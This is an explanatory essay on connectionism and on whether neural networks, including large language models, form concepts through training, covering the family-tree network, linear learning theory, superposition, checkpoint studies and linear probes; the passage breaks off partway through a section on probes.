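# Do neural networks learn concepts from training alone, and do those concepts hold up when inputs change?

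## What did connectionists promise, and what would count as a learned concept?

Connectionism is the view that networks of simple units can model thinking, and that a network's knowledge lies in the weights of the connections between its units. Its roots go back to nineteenth-century neurology and to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. It became a research programme in the 1980s, when *Parallel distributed processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) brought together connectionist models of perception, memory and language. Connectionists predicted that a network that starts with random weights and adjusts them to fit examples should form abstract concepts that nobody has written into it. Today's large language models are networks of this kind, far larger than any the connectionists could train.

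### Units, weights and training

A unit holds a single number, its activation. Connections run between units, and every connection has a weight, which may be positive or negative. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, wrote the total input to a unit j as

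x_j = Σ_i w_ji · y_i

where y_i is the activation of the i-th unit that feeds it. The activation of unit j itself is then

y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

which always falls between 0 and 1. An extra constant in the sum, the bias, sets how easily the unit turns on.

The units of a network usually form layers. The input layer holds an encoding of the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output layer holds the answer. The hidden layers between them matter most for the question of concepts, because neither the input nor the desired answer determines what a hidden unit should stand for. A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers its units compute for a given input, so a layer of 1,000 units turns each photograph or sentence into a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

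Training is a search for weights that give the right answers. The weights start out small and random. The experimenter presents an input, lets activation flow forward to the output layer, and compares the result with the desired output. Rumelhart and colleagues measured the total error as

E = ½ Σ_c Σ_j (y_j,c − d_j,c)²

where c runs over the training cases, j over the output units, and d is the desired activation. Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

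Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w

The derivative ∂E/∂w measures how fast the error changes as the weight increases, and ε sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes these derivatives efficiently by applying the chain rule to the output layer first and then to each layer below, so one backward pass yields the derivative for every weight. Gradient descent can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though better weights exist. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely did much harm in practice.

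In one of their examples, hidden units learned to detect asymmetry without anyone designing them to do so. They trained a network with six input units, each on or off, to report whether the input pattern was symmetrical about its midpoint. A single input unit carries no evidence about symmetry, so adding up the evidence from separate inputs cannot solve the task. With two hidden units, gradient descent found a solution after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign for mirror-image positions, so the inputs from a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero and left both hidden units off. The weights on each side of the midpoint were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical pattern could cancel. Any asymmetry switched on one of the hidden units, which then switched off the output.

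Language models are trained the same way on text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In next-token prediction, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is about 0.7 if p was one half, and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman tried this around 1990 with sentences built from a 23-word vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism*, his networks learned to activate only the grammatical continuations of a sentence, including sentences that were not in the training set.

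### What the connectionists promised

Most learning programs of the early 1980s compared cases and formulated explicit rules. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986) instead sought connection strengths that let a network of simple units "act as though it knew the rules".

Their smallest demonstration has four units for the sight of an object and four for its smell, with a connection from every sight unit to every smell unit. Each unit's activation can be +1 or −1. When the network is shown a rose, each of the 16 weights changes in proportion to the product of the activations at its two ends, and after enough repetitions the weights reach +0.25 or −0.25. The sight of the rose then produces its smell. If one of the four sight units goes blank, all the smell units still take the right sign, at three quarters of their strength. The same 16 weights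 can also link the sight of a steak to its smell, because the weights for the two objects can be added. This works perfectly only because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated. Similar patterns affect each other's outputs, and this simple learning rule cannot keep them apart, although later rules can.

The past-tense model was a larger test of whether a network can learn a concept without anyone programming it. It learned to convert the sound pattern of an English verb into that of its past tense, first from a small set of common verbs, many of them irregular, and then from 460 mostly regular verbs. It began to add "-ed" to new verbs and, as young children do, to make errors such as "camed" on irregular verbs it had previously got right. McClelland and colleagues concluded that the model had in effect acquired the rule, although it contained no rule and no mechanism for finding one. The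 psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince objected in 1988 that it did poorly on some new regular verbs, which suggests that it had learned something narrower than the rule.

The connectionists also expected concepts to be graded. Definitions by necessary and sufficient conditions tend to fail on exceptions. If a tiger is defined as a large black and orange feline, for example, an albino tiger is not a tiger. A network can respond more strongly to more typical cases. McClelland built a small memory model of 27 imaginary members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks, with their ages, schooling, marital status and occupations. Switching on the unit for "Jet" activated the properties "single", "in his twenties" and "junior high school education", each of which held for 9 of the 15 Jets. The network produced this typical profile even though no individual Jet had all of it and nobody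 had stored it.

The third part of the promise was generalisation to new cases. It rests on distributed representation, in which each concept is spread over many units and each unit helps to represent many concepts. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units are active for "gorilla", so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions, with no separate step of inference. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training weakens the connections from the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions remains tied to the units that distinguish chimpanzees. New concepts can also form gradually, as many small changes split one stable pattern into two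 variants, whereas a network with one unit per concept would have to assign a new unit at a particular moment.

All of this depends on the patterns for gorillas and chimpanzees being similar to begin with, and in the early demonstrations a person had usually arranged that similarity. The builder of the gang model set its connections by hand. The past-tense model received its verbs as phonetic features that its builders had adapted from linguistics. Geoffrey Hinton acknowledged in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) that many demonstrations of sensible generalisation had depended on the experimenter choosing suitably similar patterns. His family-tree network was an attempt to produce such patterns through training instead.

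### The contrast with symbolic AI

In symbolic AI, the dominant approach of the time, a programmer decided which concepts a system needed, gave each one a symbol with roughly the meaning of an English word, and wrote rules for manipulating the symbols. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, reported that connectionists had turned away from this approach partly because its systems seemed too brittle to model human expertise, and partly because writing out common sense as rules looked impractical. He proposed instead that a concept such as "tiger" is a complex pattern of activity over many units, and that the individual units stand for finer features that need not have names.

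Connectionists disagreed about how deeply distributed representations differed from symbolic schemes. Hinton and colleagues saw them as one way to implement such schemes, with some useful extra properties, and not as a rival. Smolensky considered this a surrender. He held that only an account in terms of units and weights could describe completely and precisely what a network does, and that any account in terms of concepts is an approximation. If he was right, anyone looking inside a network for the concept "tiger" should expect to find only a rough match for the word.

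Smolensky himself thought it "far from clear" that connectionist models had the computing power for high-level thought, and expected a serious empirical assessment to take at least a decade. John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, was more skeptical. In his *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), he remarked that connectionism seemed to deal with only one kind of brittleness, the kind that partial conclusions can reduce. For example, a network may well give a sensible answer to a smudged picture of a tiger but still fail in ways unrelated to smudging.

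### Two meanings of "emergence"

Connectionists often describe concepts as "emerging" from training. In the literature on large language models, the word has acquired a different meaning, and the two are easy to confuse.

The newer meaning of emergence concerns scale. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and the trend among small models doesn't predict it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Part of the jump may come from how researchers score answers. If a four-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 6%. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily to 90%, its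 score climbs to 66%, with most of the gain near the end. A follow-up study found that smoother measures turn some of the reported jumps into gradual improvements, though other researchers question how widely this holds.

The older meaning concerns what forms inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word for cases where success at a task comes with a new coarse-grained representation, a small set of internal variables that predict the system's behaviour without reference to the underlying details. In fluid dynamics, for example, an engineer can work with water's pressure and total mass and ignore the individual molecules. Their example from AI is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone and was found to have an internal representation of the board. Its builders got this result without scaling anything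 up. Krakauer and colleagues consider the case promising but unproven, because other researchers have described the same internals as a large collection of heuristics.

Neither kind of emergence implies the other. An ability could appear abruptly because a model had memorised enough, and a concept could form smoothly over training without a jump in test scores. The connectionist prediction is about internal representations, so we cannot confirm or refute it from a graph of accuracy against model size.

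Another complaint is that the word explains nothing in either use. In *The Futility of Emergence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out that everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller parts, so learning that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" doesn't help anyone make new predictions. He accepted the phrase "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific model with moving parts. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that the label is informative, because calling consciousness emergent says more than calling it a phenomenon. That seems right, but the label adds little. Applied to a concept in a network, it means that no programmer put the concept there, but it doesn't explain how the concept came about.

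A better answer comes from *Letting structure emerge*, in which McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) argued against a different opponent, the school that models thinking as probabilistic choice among ready-made structures. They insisted on specifying the mechanism. They open with the example of an anthill, which can rise several metres although no ant has a plan of it. Ants carry grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest, and the passages form as a by-product.

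McClelland and colleagues gave two cases from psychology. In the first, a network learns to complete statements such as "canary can" with "move", "grow", "fly" and "sing". It learns to separate plants from animals first and kinds of animal later, with no taxonomy built in. If dogs are common in its training data, it goes through a stage of calling a goat "dog". The second case is a mistake made by infants aged eight to ten months, who see a toy moved to a new hiding place but still reach for the old place. The traditional explanation is that they lack the concept of an object that continues to exist when hidden. McClelland and colleagues favour a model in which memories of earlier reaches compete with what the infant has just seen. The model predicted that infants would sometimes make the error even when no toy was hidden, and that they would stop making it if their posture was changed. Experiments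 confirmed both predictions.

These models meet Yudkowsky's standard, since each is specific enough to be wrong. The infant case also shows that inferring concepts from behaviour can mislead, because an error that looked like a missing concept came from how the body plans a reach. Large language models are a harder case. Their training procedure is fully known, but finding out which concepts a particular model has formed also requires examining the model itself.

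### Four tests for a learned concept

What should they look for? "The network has learned the concept of a dog" can mean several things, some much stronger than others.

The weakest is detection, which means that some internal representation responds to dogs across varied examples, such as photographs of different breeds, a drawing, or a sentence about a terrier, but not to wolves or cats. Researchers often check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the category from the network's activation vectors. Detection alone proves little, because a layer can contain information that the network doesn't use to produce its answers.

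The test of use therefore checks whether the network relies on the representation. If it does, changing the representation should change the network's behaviour in a predictable way. In an intervention, the researcher alters an activation vector partway through the computation to add or remove "dog", then checks whether the output changes to match. A representation that passes the tests of both detection and use is a learned concept in the basic sense of the term.

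Besides recognising a concept and acting on it, people can combine it with others in ways they have never met. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog". The test of combination is whether a network can do the same. Hinton and colleagues had already seen a difficulty, which they called the binding problem. Suppose one group of units encodes the horizontal position of a dot and another group its vertical position. If the network is shown two dots, two units come on in each group, and nothing indicates which horizontal position belongs with which vertical one. In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made combination the basis of a general objection to connectionism.

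The last test, stability, is whether the representation still tracks the category and still has the same effect on behaviour when the inputs differ from those in training.

The symmetry network shows that a network can pass some tests for a learned concept without passing all of them. Its two hidden units detect whether each of the 64 patterns is asymmetric, and the output depends on them, so it passes on detection and use. It has no other concept to combine with this one. Its stability cannot be tested, because the training set contained every input that six on-off units can represent.

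### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced a network's training data and the process that produces its later inputs. The standard mathematics of learning mostly does not account for it. Krakauer and colleagues note that the usual formal measures of generalisation apply to stationary environments, where new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A network can therefore score well on examples held back from its own data set and still fail the test of stability.

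In the simplest kind of shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but P(y | x), the probability of each correct label y given an input x, stays the same. For example, a network trained to recognise animals in daylight photographs might be used on footage filmed at night. The correct label for a fox is the same at night, so a failure to recognise one counts against the claim that the network had learned the concept "fox".

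In another kind, the link itself changes, so P(y | x) differs. For example, a network might estimate from a list of symptoms whether a patient has influenza. If a new virus with the same symptoms begins to spread, a smaller share of patients with those symptoms will have influenza. The network's estimates will then be wrong, but so would those of a good doctor who had not heard about the virus. This error shows that the network lacks recent information, and is poor evidence about the quality of its concepts.

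The mix of groups can also change while everything within each group stays the same. A network that classifies photographs of skin lesions might be 95% accurate on light skin and 70% accurate on dark skin. If 95% of the training photographs show light skin, its overall accuracy on data with the same mix is just under 94%. In a clinic where half the patients have dark skin, overall accuracy falls to 82.5% because more of the patients belong to the group on which the network was already less accurate. Testing whether the concept holds up therefore requires measuring accuracy separately for each group.

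## How can training on prediction produce concepts?

Training changes a network's weights only to reduce its errors. If a concept forms, it is probably because one internal feature can improve predictions on many examples. Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 family-tree network is small enough that we can see this in its individual units.

### The family-tree network

Hinton drew up two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Using twelve relationships, such as father, wife and niece, he expressed both trees as 104 facts of the form "Colin, mother, Victoria". The network received the first two terms and had to produce the third.

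The network in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* has 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships, and each input turns on one unit in each group. This encoding doesn't show who resembles whom. Colin's unit has no more in common with his sister's than with an Italian grandfather's. The person units feed only six hidden units, and the relationship units feed another six. Both groups of hidden units feed a layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each possible answer.

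All information about the first person must therefore pass through six units. Five on-off units would be enough to give each of the 24 people an arbitrary code, so the bottleneck alone doesn't force the units to represent meaningful features. But with arbitrary codes, the later layers would have to learn each fact more or less separately. Gradient descent adjusts the codes and the later weights together, and if the codes group people in useful ways, one later unit can help with many facts. Hinton called this kind of shared step a micro-inference. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship joins people of the same age, the answer must be an old person.

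He trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes. After each update he also reduced every weight by 0.2%, so weights that did little to lower the error shrank toward zero. After training, one of the six person units separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others did not encode nationality, so counterparts in the two families had very similar codes. Another unit encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and another encoded the branch of the family, although neither generation nor branch appears in any of the 104 facts.

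No unit encoded the first person's sex. Hinton's explanation was that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman. One of the six relationship units was devoted to the sex of the answer. He expected that a relationship such as "spouse", which leaves the sex of the answer open, would have pushed the network to encode the first person's sex too. The concepts a network forms depend on what it has to predict, so it can lack a concept that people consider basic if the task never required it.

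Hinton held back four facts for testing. The network got all four right in one run and three in a second run, which started from different random weights. Simple association would have favoured wrong answers, because in training the first person in each test fact had appeared only with other answers. But four facts make a very small test. The shared codes also caused a small error in every test case, slightly activating the right person's counterpart in the other family. Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* later presented a method that generalised better on the family task than any published before it.

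### Why broad distinctions come first

Hinton had no general theory of how a set of examples should determine what a network generalises. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly what a simplified network learns and when. Their network is linear, which means that each unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs without any further function. It has one input unit per item and one output unit per property, with a hidden layer between them:

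h = W₁x,  ŷ = W₂h

Here x identifies the item, h is the hidden layer's activation vector, and ŷ is the list of predicted properties.

A slightly larger version of their example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four can grow. The canary and the salmon can move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Each also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. This gives a table M of ones and zeros, with seven rows for properties and four columns for items.

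Singular value decomposition splits any such table into a sum of simple patterns, called modes:

M = Σ_α s_α · u_α · v_αᵀ

Each mode pairs a pattern over the items, v, with a pattern over the properties, u. Its singular value s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. To find the modes here, count the properties that each pair of items shares. Every item shares three with itself, two with the other member of its kingdom, and one with each member of the other kingdom:

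| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

This matrix scales the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) by 7 and the vector (1, 1, −1, −1), which contrasts animals with plants, by 3. It does not change (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates canary from salmon, or (0, 0, 1, −1), which separates oak from rose. The singular values are the square roots of these factors: √7 ≈ 2.65 for what all living things have in common, √3 ≈ 1.73 for animal versus plant, and 1 for each of the two distinctions between species.

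Saxe and colleagues showed that a network starting from small random weights learns each mode independently of the others. Let a be the strength that a mode has reached in the network so far. For a single mode, their equations reduce to

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. The factor a appears because gradient descent changes each layer's weights in proportion to the weights in the other layer. While both are tiny, almost nothing happens. Then growth feeds on itself, and finally it levels off as a approaches s. A mode that starts at a small strength ε comes within ε of its final strength after a time

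t ≈ (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

Apart from the logarithm, this is proportional to 1/s. With ε = 0.01, the network has learned "living thing" after about 2.1τ, "animal versus plant" after 3.0τ, and the individual species after 4.6τ.

This order depends on the hidden layer, even though a hidden layer doesn't let a linear network compute anything new. In a linear network without one, the equation is τ · db/dt = s − b, and the learning time is τ · ln(s/ε). The same modes would take 5.6τ, 5.2τ and 4.6τ, so the network would learn them at roughly the same time.

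The sequence also produces temporary errors. The table below lists the network's predictions for the salmon, assuming for simplicity that the network finishes each stage before starting the next.

| Property | After "living thing" | After "animal versus plant" | After single species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Has roots | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
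| Can fly | ¼ | ½ | 0 |
| Has bark | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Has petals | ¼ | 0 | 0 |

Halfway through training, the network predicts flying and swimming equally strongly for salmon, although no example linked salmon with flying. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones. The errors arise because the fastest way to reduce the total error can temporarily make a few individual predictions worse. Saxe and colleagues proved that this never happens in a network without a hidden layer.

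The hidden layer changes as the predictions change. Until the network learns to distinguish species, the canary and the salmon have the same activation vector, and both lie on the same side of the "animal versus plant" direction. These vectors determine how the network generalises. If it learns a new fact about canaries by changing only the output weights, it extends that fact to another item j with strength (h_j · h_canary)/‖h_canary‖², where h_j is the activation vector for item j. This strength is 1 for every item after the first stage. After the second, it is still 1 for the salmon but 0.21 for the oak, and by the end of training it is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak. Children's generalisations also narrow as they grow older.

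The theory also specifies when a category is too weak to learn. Suppose that a category covers K_o of N_o items and K_f of N_f features, and that its features occur with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. Its coherence is

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

and a network learns nothing of the category if C is 1 or less. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features reaches about 1.26 when the first factor equals 1, so the network can learn it despite its small size. This formula assumes categories that don't overlap. With nested categories, broad ones need not come first. If neighbouring categories have opposite features, the finer distinction can have the larger singular value, and the network then learns it sooner.

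### What the linear model leaves out

A linear network could not solve the family-tree task, because it would add one contribution from the person and another from the relationship. Replacing "father" with "aunt" would change the output in the same way for everybody, so the network could not pick out Colin's aunts. Saxe and colleagues list other tasks that need nonlinear processing, including context-dependent computations and binding items to roles in an event. Their results also depend on small starting weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs.

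A language model learns from text rather than a table of properties, so a similar structure would have to come from the way people use words. Nava and Wyart (2026) found in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that word use can produce such a structure. They measured how much more often two words occur near each other than their separate frequencies would predict, and compared this with the words' distance in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. On average, the tendency to co-occur fell to about 29% of its previous value with each extra step between the words in the hierarchy.

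Nava and Wyart proved that any tendency that stays positive and falls with distance yields modes in a fixed order of strength. In a small tree of organisms, the strongest mode has the same sign for every word. The next separates animals from plants, and the two after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector based on its neighbours in text, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, uses to score possible next tokens. In trees of 15 words drawn from many parts of WordNet, both sets of vectors matched the predictions much better than they did after the words were randomly reassigned.

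This explains how a concept hierarchy can form without any mechanism devoted to hierarchies. So finding "animal" above "bird" in a model's vectors shows that the model has learned a statistical pattern, but not that it uses the pattern to draw conclusions about birds. The test excluded words with several meanings, and the theory does not cover how a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, changes during training.

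### More features than dimensions

A linear network with 1,000 hidden units can hold at most 1,000 modes, because each needs a direction at right angles to all the others. Text can be about far more things than any layer has units. In superposition, a layer gets around this limit by storing more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them.

Suppose a layer has two units and must store three features, each either on or off. Each feature is assigned an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120° between any two arrows. The layer's activation vector is the sum of the arrows for the features that are on. A feature's reading is the projection of this vector onto its arrow, with negative values replaced by zero. If only the first feature is on, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are on, the readings are ½,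 ½ and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. If all three are on, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

The alternative is to give two features a unit each and ignore the third. Which is better depends on how often the features occur. If each occurs independently in 5% of cases, two rarely occur together, so the average squared error is about 0.004 with superposition and 0.05 without it. If each occurs half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.50, so ignoring the third feature is better. Superposition depends on setting negative readings to zero, which a linear network cannot do.

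Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that training alone produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually on, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was off 90% of the time, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon overlap by 0.31, so the network must subtract a small threshold to filter out the interference.

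In the distributed representations of the 1980s, overlap was useful because it reflected similarity, as with the chimpanzees and gorillas. In superposition, features can overlap because the network has more features than units, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. Hinton could identify individual units that represented generation and nationality, but inspecting a language model's units in the same way gives confusing results, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the features. Elhage and colleagues also reported evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial inputs.

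### The order of learning in language models

Researchers can follow concept formation in a real language model if its developers saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a 2024 study in which Tyler Chang and colleagues compared checkpoints of models with about 124 million weights to n-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the preceding n − 1 words in a collection of text. Around step 1,000, the networks' predictions were closest to those of a 1-gram model, which uses only how common each word is. Later, they were closest to those of 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order.

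A network could get from word counts to abstract categories in two ways. It might first store what goes with each word and later group words that behave alike. Or it might first learn about whole classes of words and then learn how individual words differ, as the linear theory would suggest. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) compared these possibilities at 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers.

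Their main test used classes of verbs. English sentences usually continue with a recipient, such as "public" or "family", after "give … to the", and with a place, such as "airport", after "go … to the". For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word probabilities over many real sentences cut off at this point, then measured the distance between the averages for each pair of verbs. If the model learned verb by verb, the averages for "give" and "sell" should separate before those for the giving verbs as a group separated from those for the motion verbs.

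The verb classes separated about 50 training steps before any differences appeared within them. In a second pair of classes, represented by "speak with" and "spray with", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. The verbs within each class then kept diverging until training ended, long after the difference between classes had peaked. A lead of 50 steps is small in a run of 400,000, but a comparison with simple counting makes it more convincing. When Jian and Manning counted which words occurred with each verb in the same training text, individual verbs diverged before the classes did. The network's early classes therefore came from the way it learned rather than from word counts alone.

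Across three runs, the model learned other grammatical categories in a consistent order. Verbs that need an object came first, within the first 100 steps, followed by the verb classes, and then relative clauses after about 1,000 steps. The model learned relative clauses separately for different verbs rather than as one general concept, at around step 950 for verbs like "speak" and around step 1,900 for verbs like "give". These results come from one small model trained on English, and they describe its predictions, not its internal representations.

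### Sudden and random onsets

The linear theory predicts sudden transitions at times that depend mainly on the data. In language models, chance plays a larger part. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs for each size. Each of the ten runs had a different random seed, a number that sets the starting weights. In one task, the model had to complete a repeated sequence. The text ran from "1" to "9", then started again at "1" and stopped after "8", so the correct next token was "9".

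Models of the same size acquired this ability at widely different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million succeeded, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. In each successful run, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. But most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change that looks instantaneous could have taken several hundred steps.

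The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weights almost evenly. Afterwards, some concentrated on the previous token and others on the token to copy. Baherwani and colleagues transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the checkpoint from just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the network was already nearly ready before the jump.

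An artificial task suggests why finding these patterns can take so long. A small transformer was given 16 random bits and had to compute 16 new ones, each of which depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Knowing one or two of the three bits gives no information about the answer, so a partly correct attention pattern barely reduces the error. During training, the error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly each time the network found the right three bits for one output. When the experimenters biased attention towards the right bits, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

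Copying a sequence is not yet a concept, but the same mechanism helps models determine what an ambiguous word means. Trott reports that Pythia models began to distinguish "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from "lamb" in "friendly lamb" at around training step 1,000. At the same time, some attention heads in the smallest model began to attend from "lamb" to the word before it. Disabling such heads made the models worse at telling the meanings apart. In small models, these heads apparently did little more than attend to the previous word. In larger models, they also worked when the wording or position of the clue changed.

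### When a concept becomes readable and when it affects behaviour

A model may contain a concept before its behaviour reveals it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 linguistic properties through the training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion weights. The properties included a word's frequency, its part of speech and whether it names a person or place. At each of 19 checkpoints, they trained probes to find the directions in activation space that carried each property.

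Wang and colleagues then measured how strongly training was acting on those directions. The gradient of the prediction error with respect to an activation vector shows which changes to the vector would affect the error most. If ten directions in a 1,000-dimensional layer contain 4% of the squared gradient, they have four times the 1% expected by chance. The score is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, in this case log₂ 4 = 2. They subtracted the score of a control probe trained on random labels and called the result Concept Energy.

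The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. This fits the idea that a concept forms because prediction requires it. But the order depends on which event is used. The point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before the probe's steepest improvement for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model. About 45% of the layer-by-layer curves had more than one peak, and some of these peaks came after the probe had stopped improving, so training may continue to change a concept that is already readable.

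For subject–verb agreement, the probe for whether the coming verb should be singular or plural improved fastest at around step 300, and Concept Energy peaked at about the same time. In a test of behaviour, the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest at around step 1,400. Part of this delay may come from the probe, because its early signal could reflect the last word before the verb more than the subject of the sentence. A classifier that saw only that word was right 85% of the time.

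### Adding concepts to a trained model

Concepts can also interfere with one another while a model learns them. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave invented names to 1,000 real concepts, half concrete and half abstract. They wrote facts about each concept, such as what it can do or what kind of thing it is, and continued the next-token training of four existing models on these sentences. They tested the models with wordings that had not appeared in training.

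The models learned some concepts much better than others, and the concepts they had learned most strongly also tended to weaken most when training moved on to unrelated text. Similar concepts interfered with each other. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept together with the 100 most similar ones, it gave the right answers an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.76 for the 100 least similar. The gap was smaller in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, at 0.78 against 0.89. The connectionists had met the same difficulty in their smallest networks, where similar patterns disturbed each other's outputs. However, training first on which concepts are kinds of others improved later learning of synonyms and opposites by 64%.

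Since the facts came from real concepts, the models may have matched new names to concepts they already had, which is easier than forming a concept from nothing. For example, a model that learns that a "blicket" barks, has four legs and is kept as a pet can attach the name to its existing representation of dogs.

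## What concepts have been found inside large language models?

Researchers look for concepts inside large language models with probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders, the last of which can find concepts nobody has named in advance. With all three methods, researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space.

### Concepts as directions

This idea became popular in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues completed analogies by doing arithmetic on word vectors. They took the vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". Apart from those three words, "queen" had the vector closest to the result. The search has to leave out the three words because "king" itself is often the closest. The method works if the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so that one direction represents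 the difference in gender.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent most of their concepts as directions. An activation vector h is then approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each v is a concept direction and its coefficient a measures how strongly the concept is present. For any given token, most of the coefficients are zero. Superposition lets a layer have many more such directions than dimensions.

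Occasionally the direction that represents a concept is a single unit. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the review was positive or negative. When they fixed this "sentiment neuron" at a high or low value, the network wrote praise or complaints, respectively.

Other concepts need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle keeps each day next to the days before and after it, which takes two dimensions because a line would separate the two days at its ends. Many researchers therefore hold a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a concept may occupy a small subspace instead of a line.

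### Probes

To build a probe for "dog", a researcher collects sentences about dogs and sentences about other things, runs each one through the model, and records the activation vector h at a chosen layer. A linear probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

This is the same calculation as in a unit of the symmetry network. A bias b is added to a weighted sum of the inputs, w · h, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. That number, p, is the estimated probability that the sentence is about a dog. Gradient descent adjusts w and b to raise p for the dog sentences and lower it for the others, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

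A simpler method needs no training. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation vector for sentences with the concept minus the average for sentences without it:

v = mean(h | dog) − mean(h | no dog)

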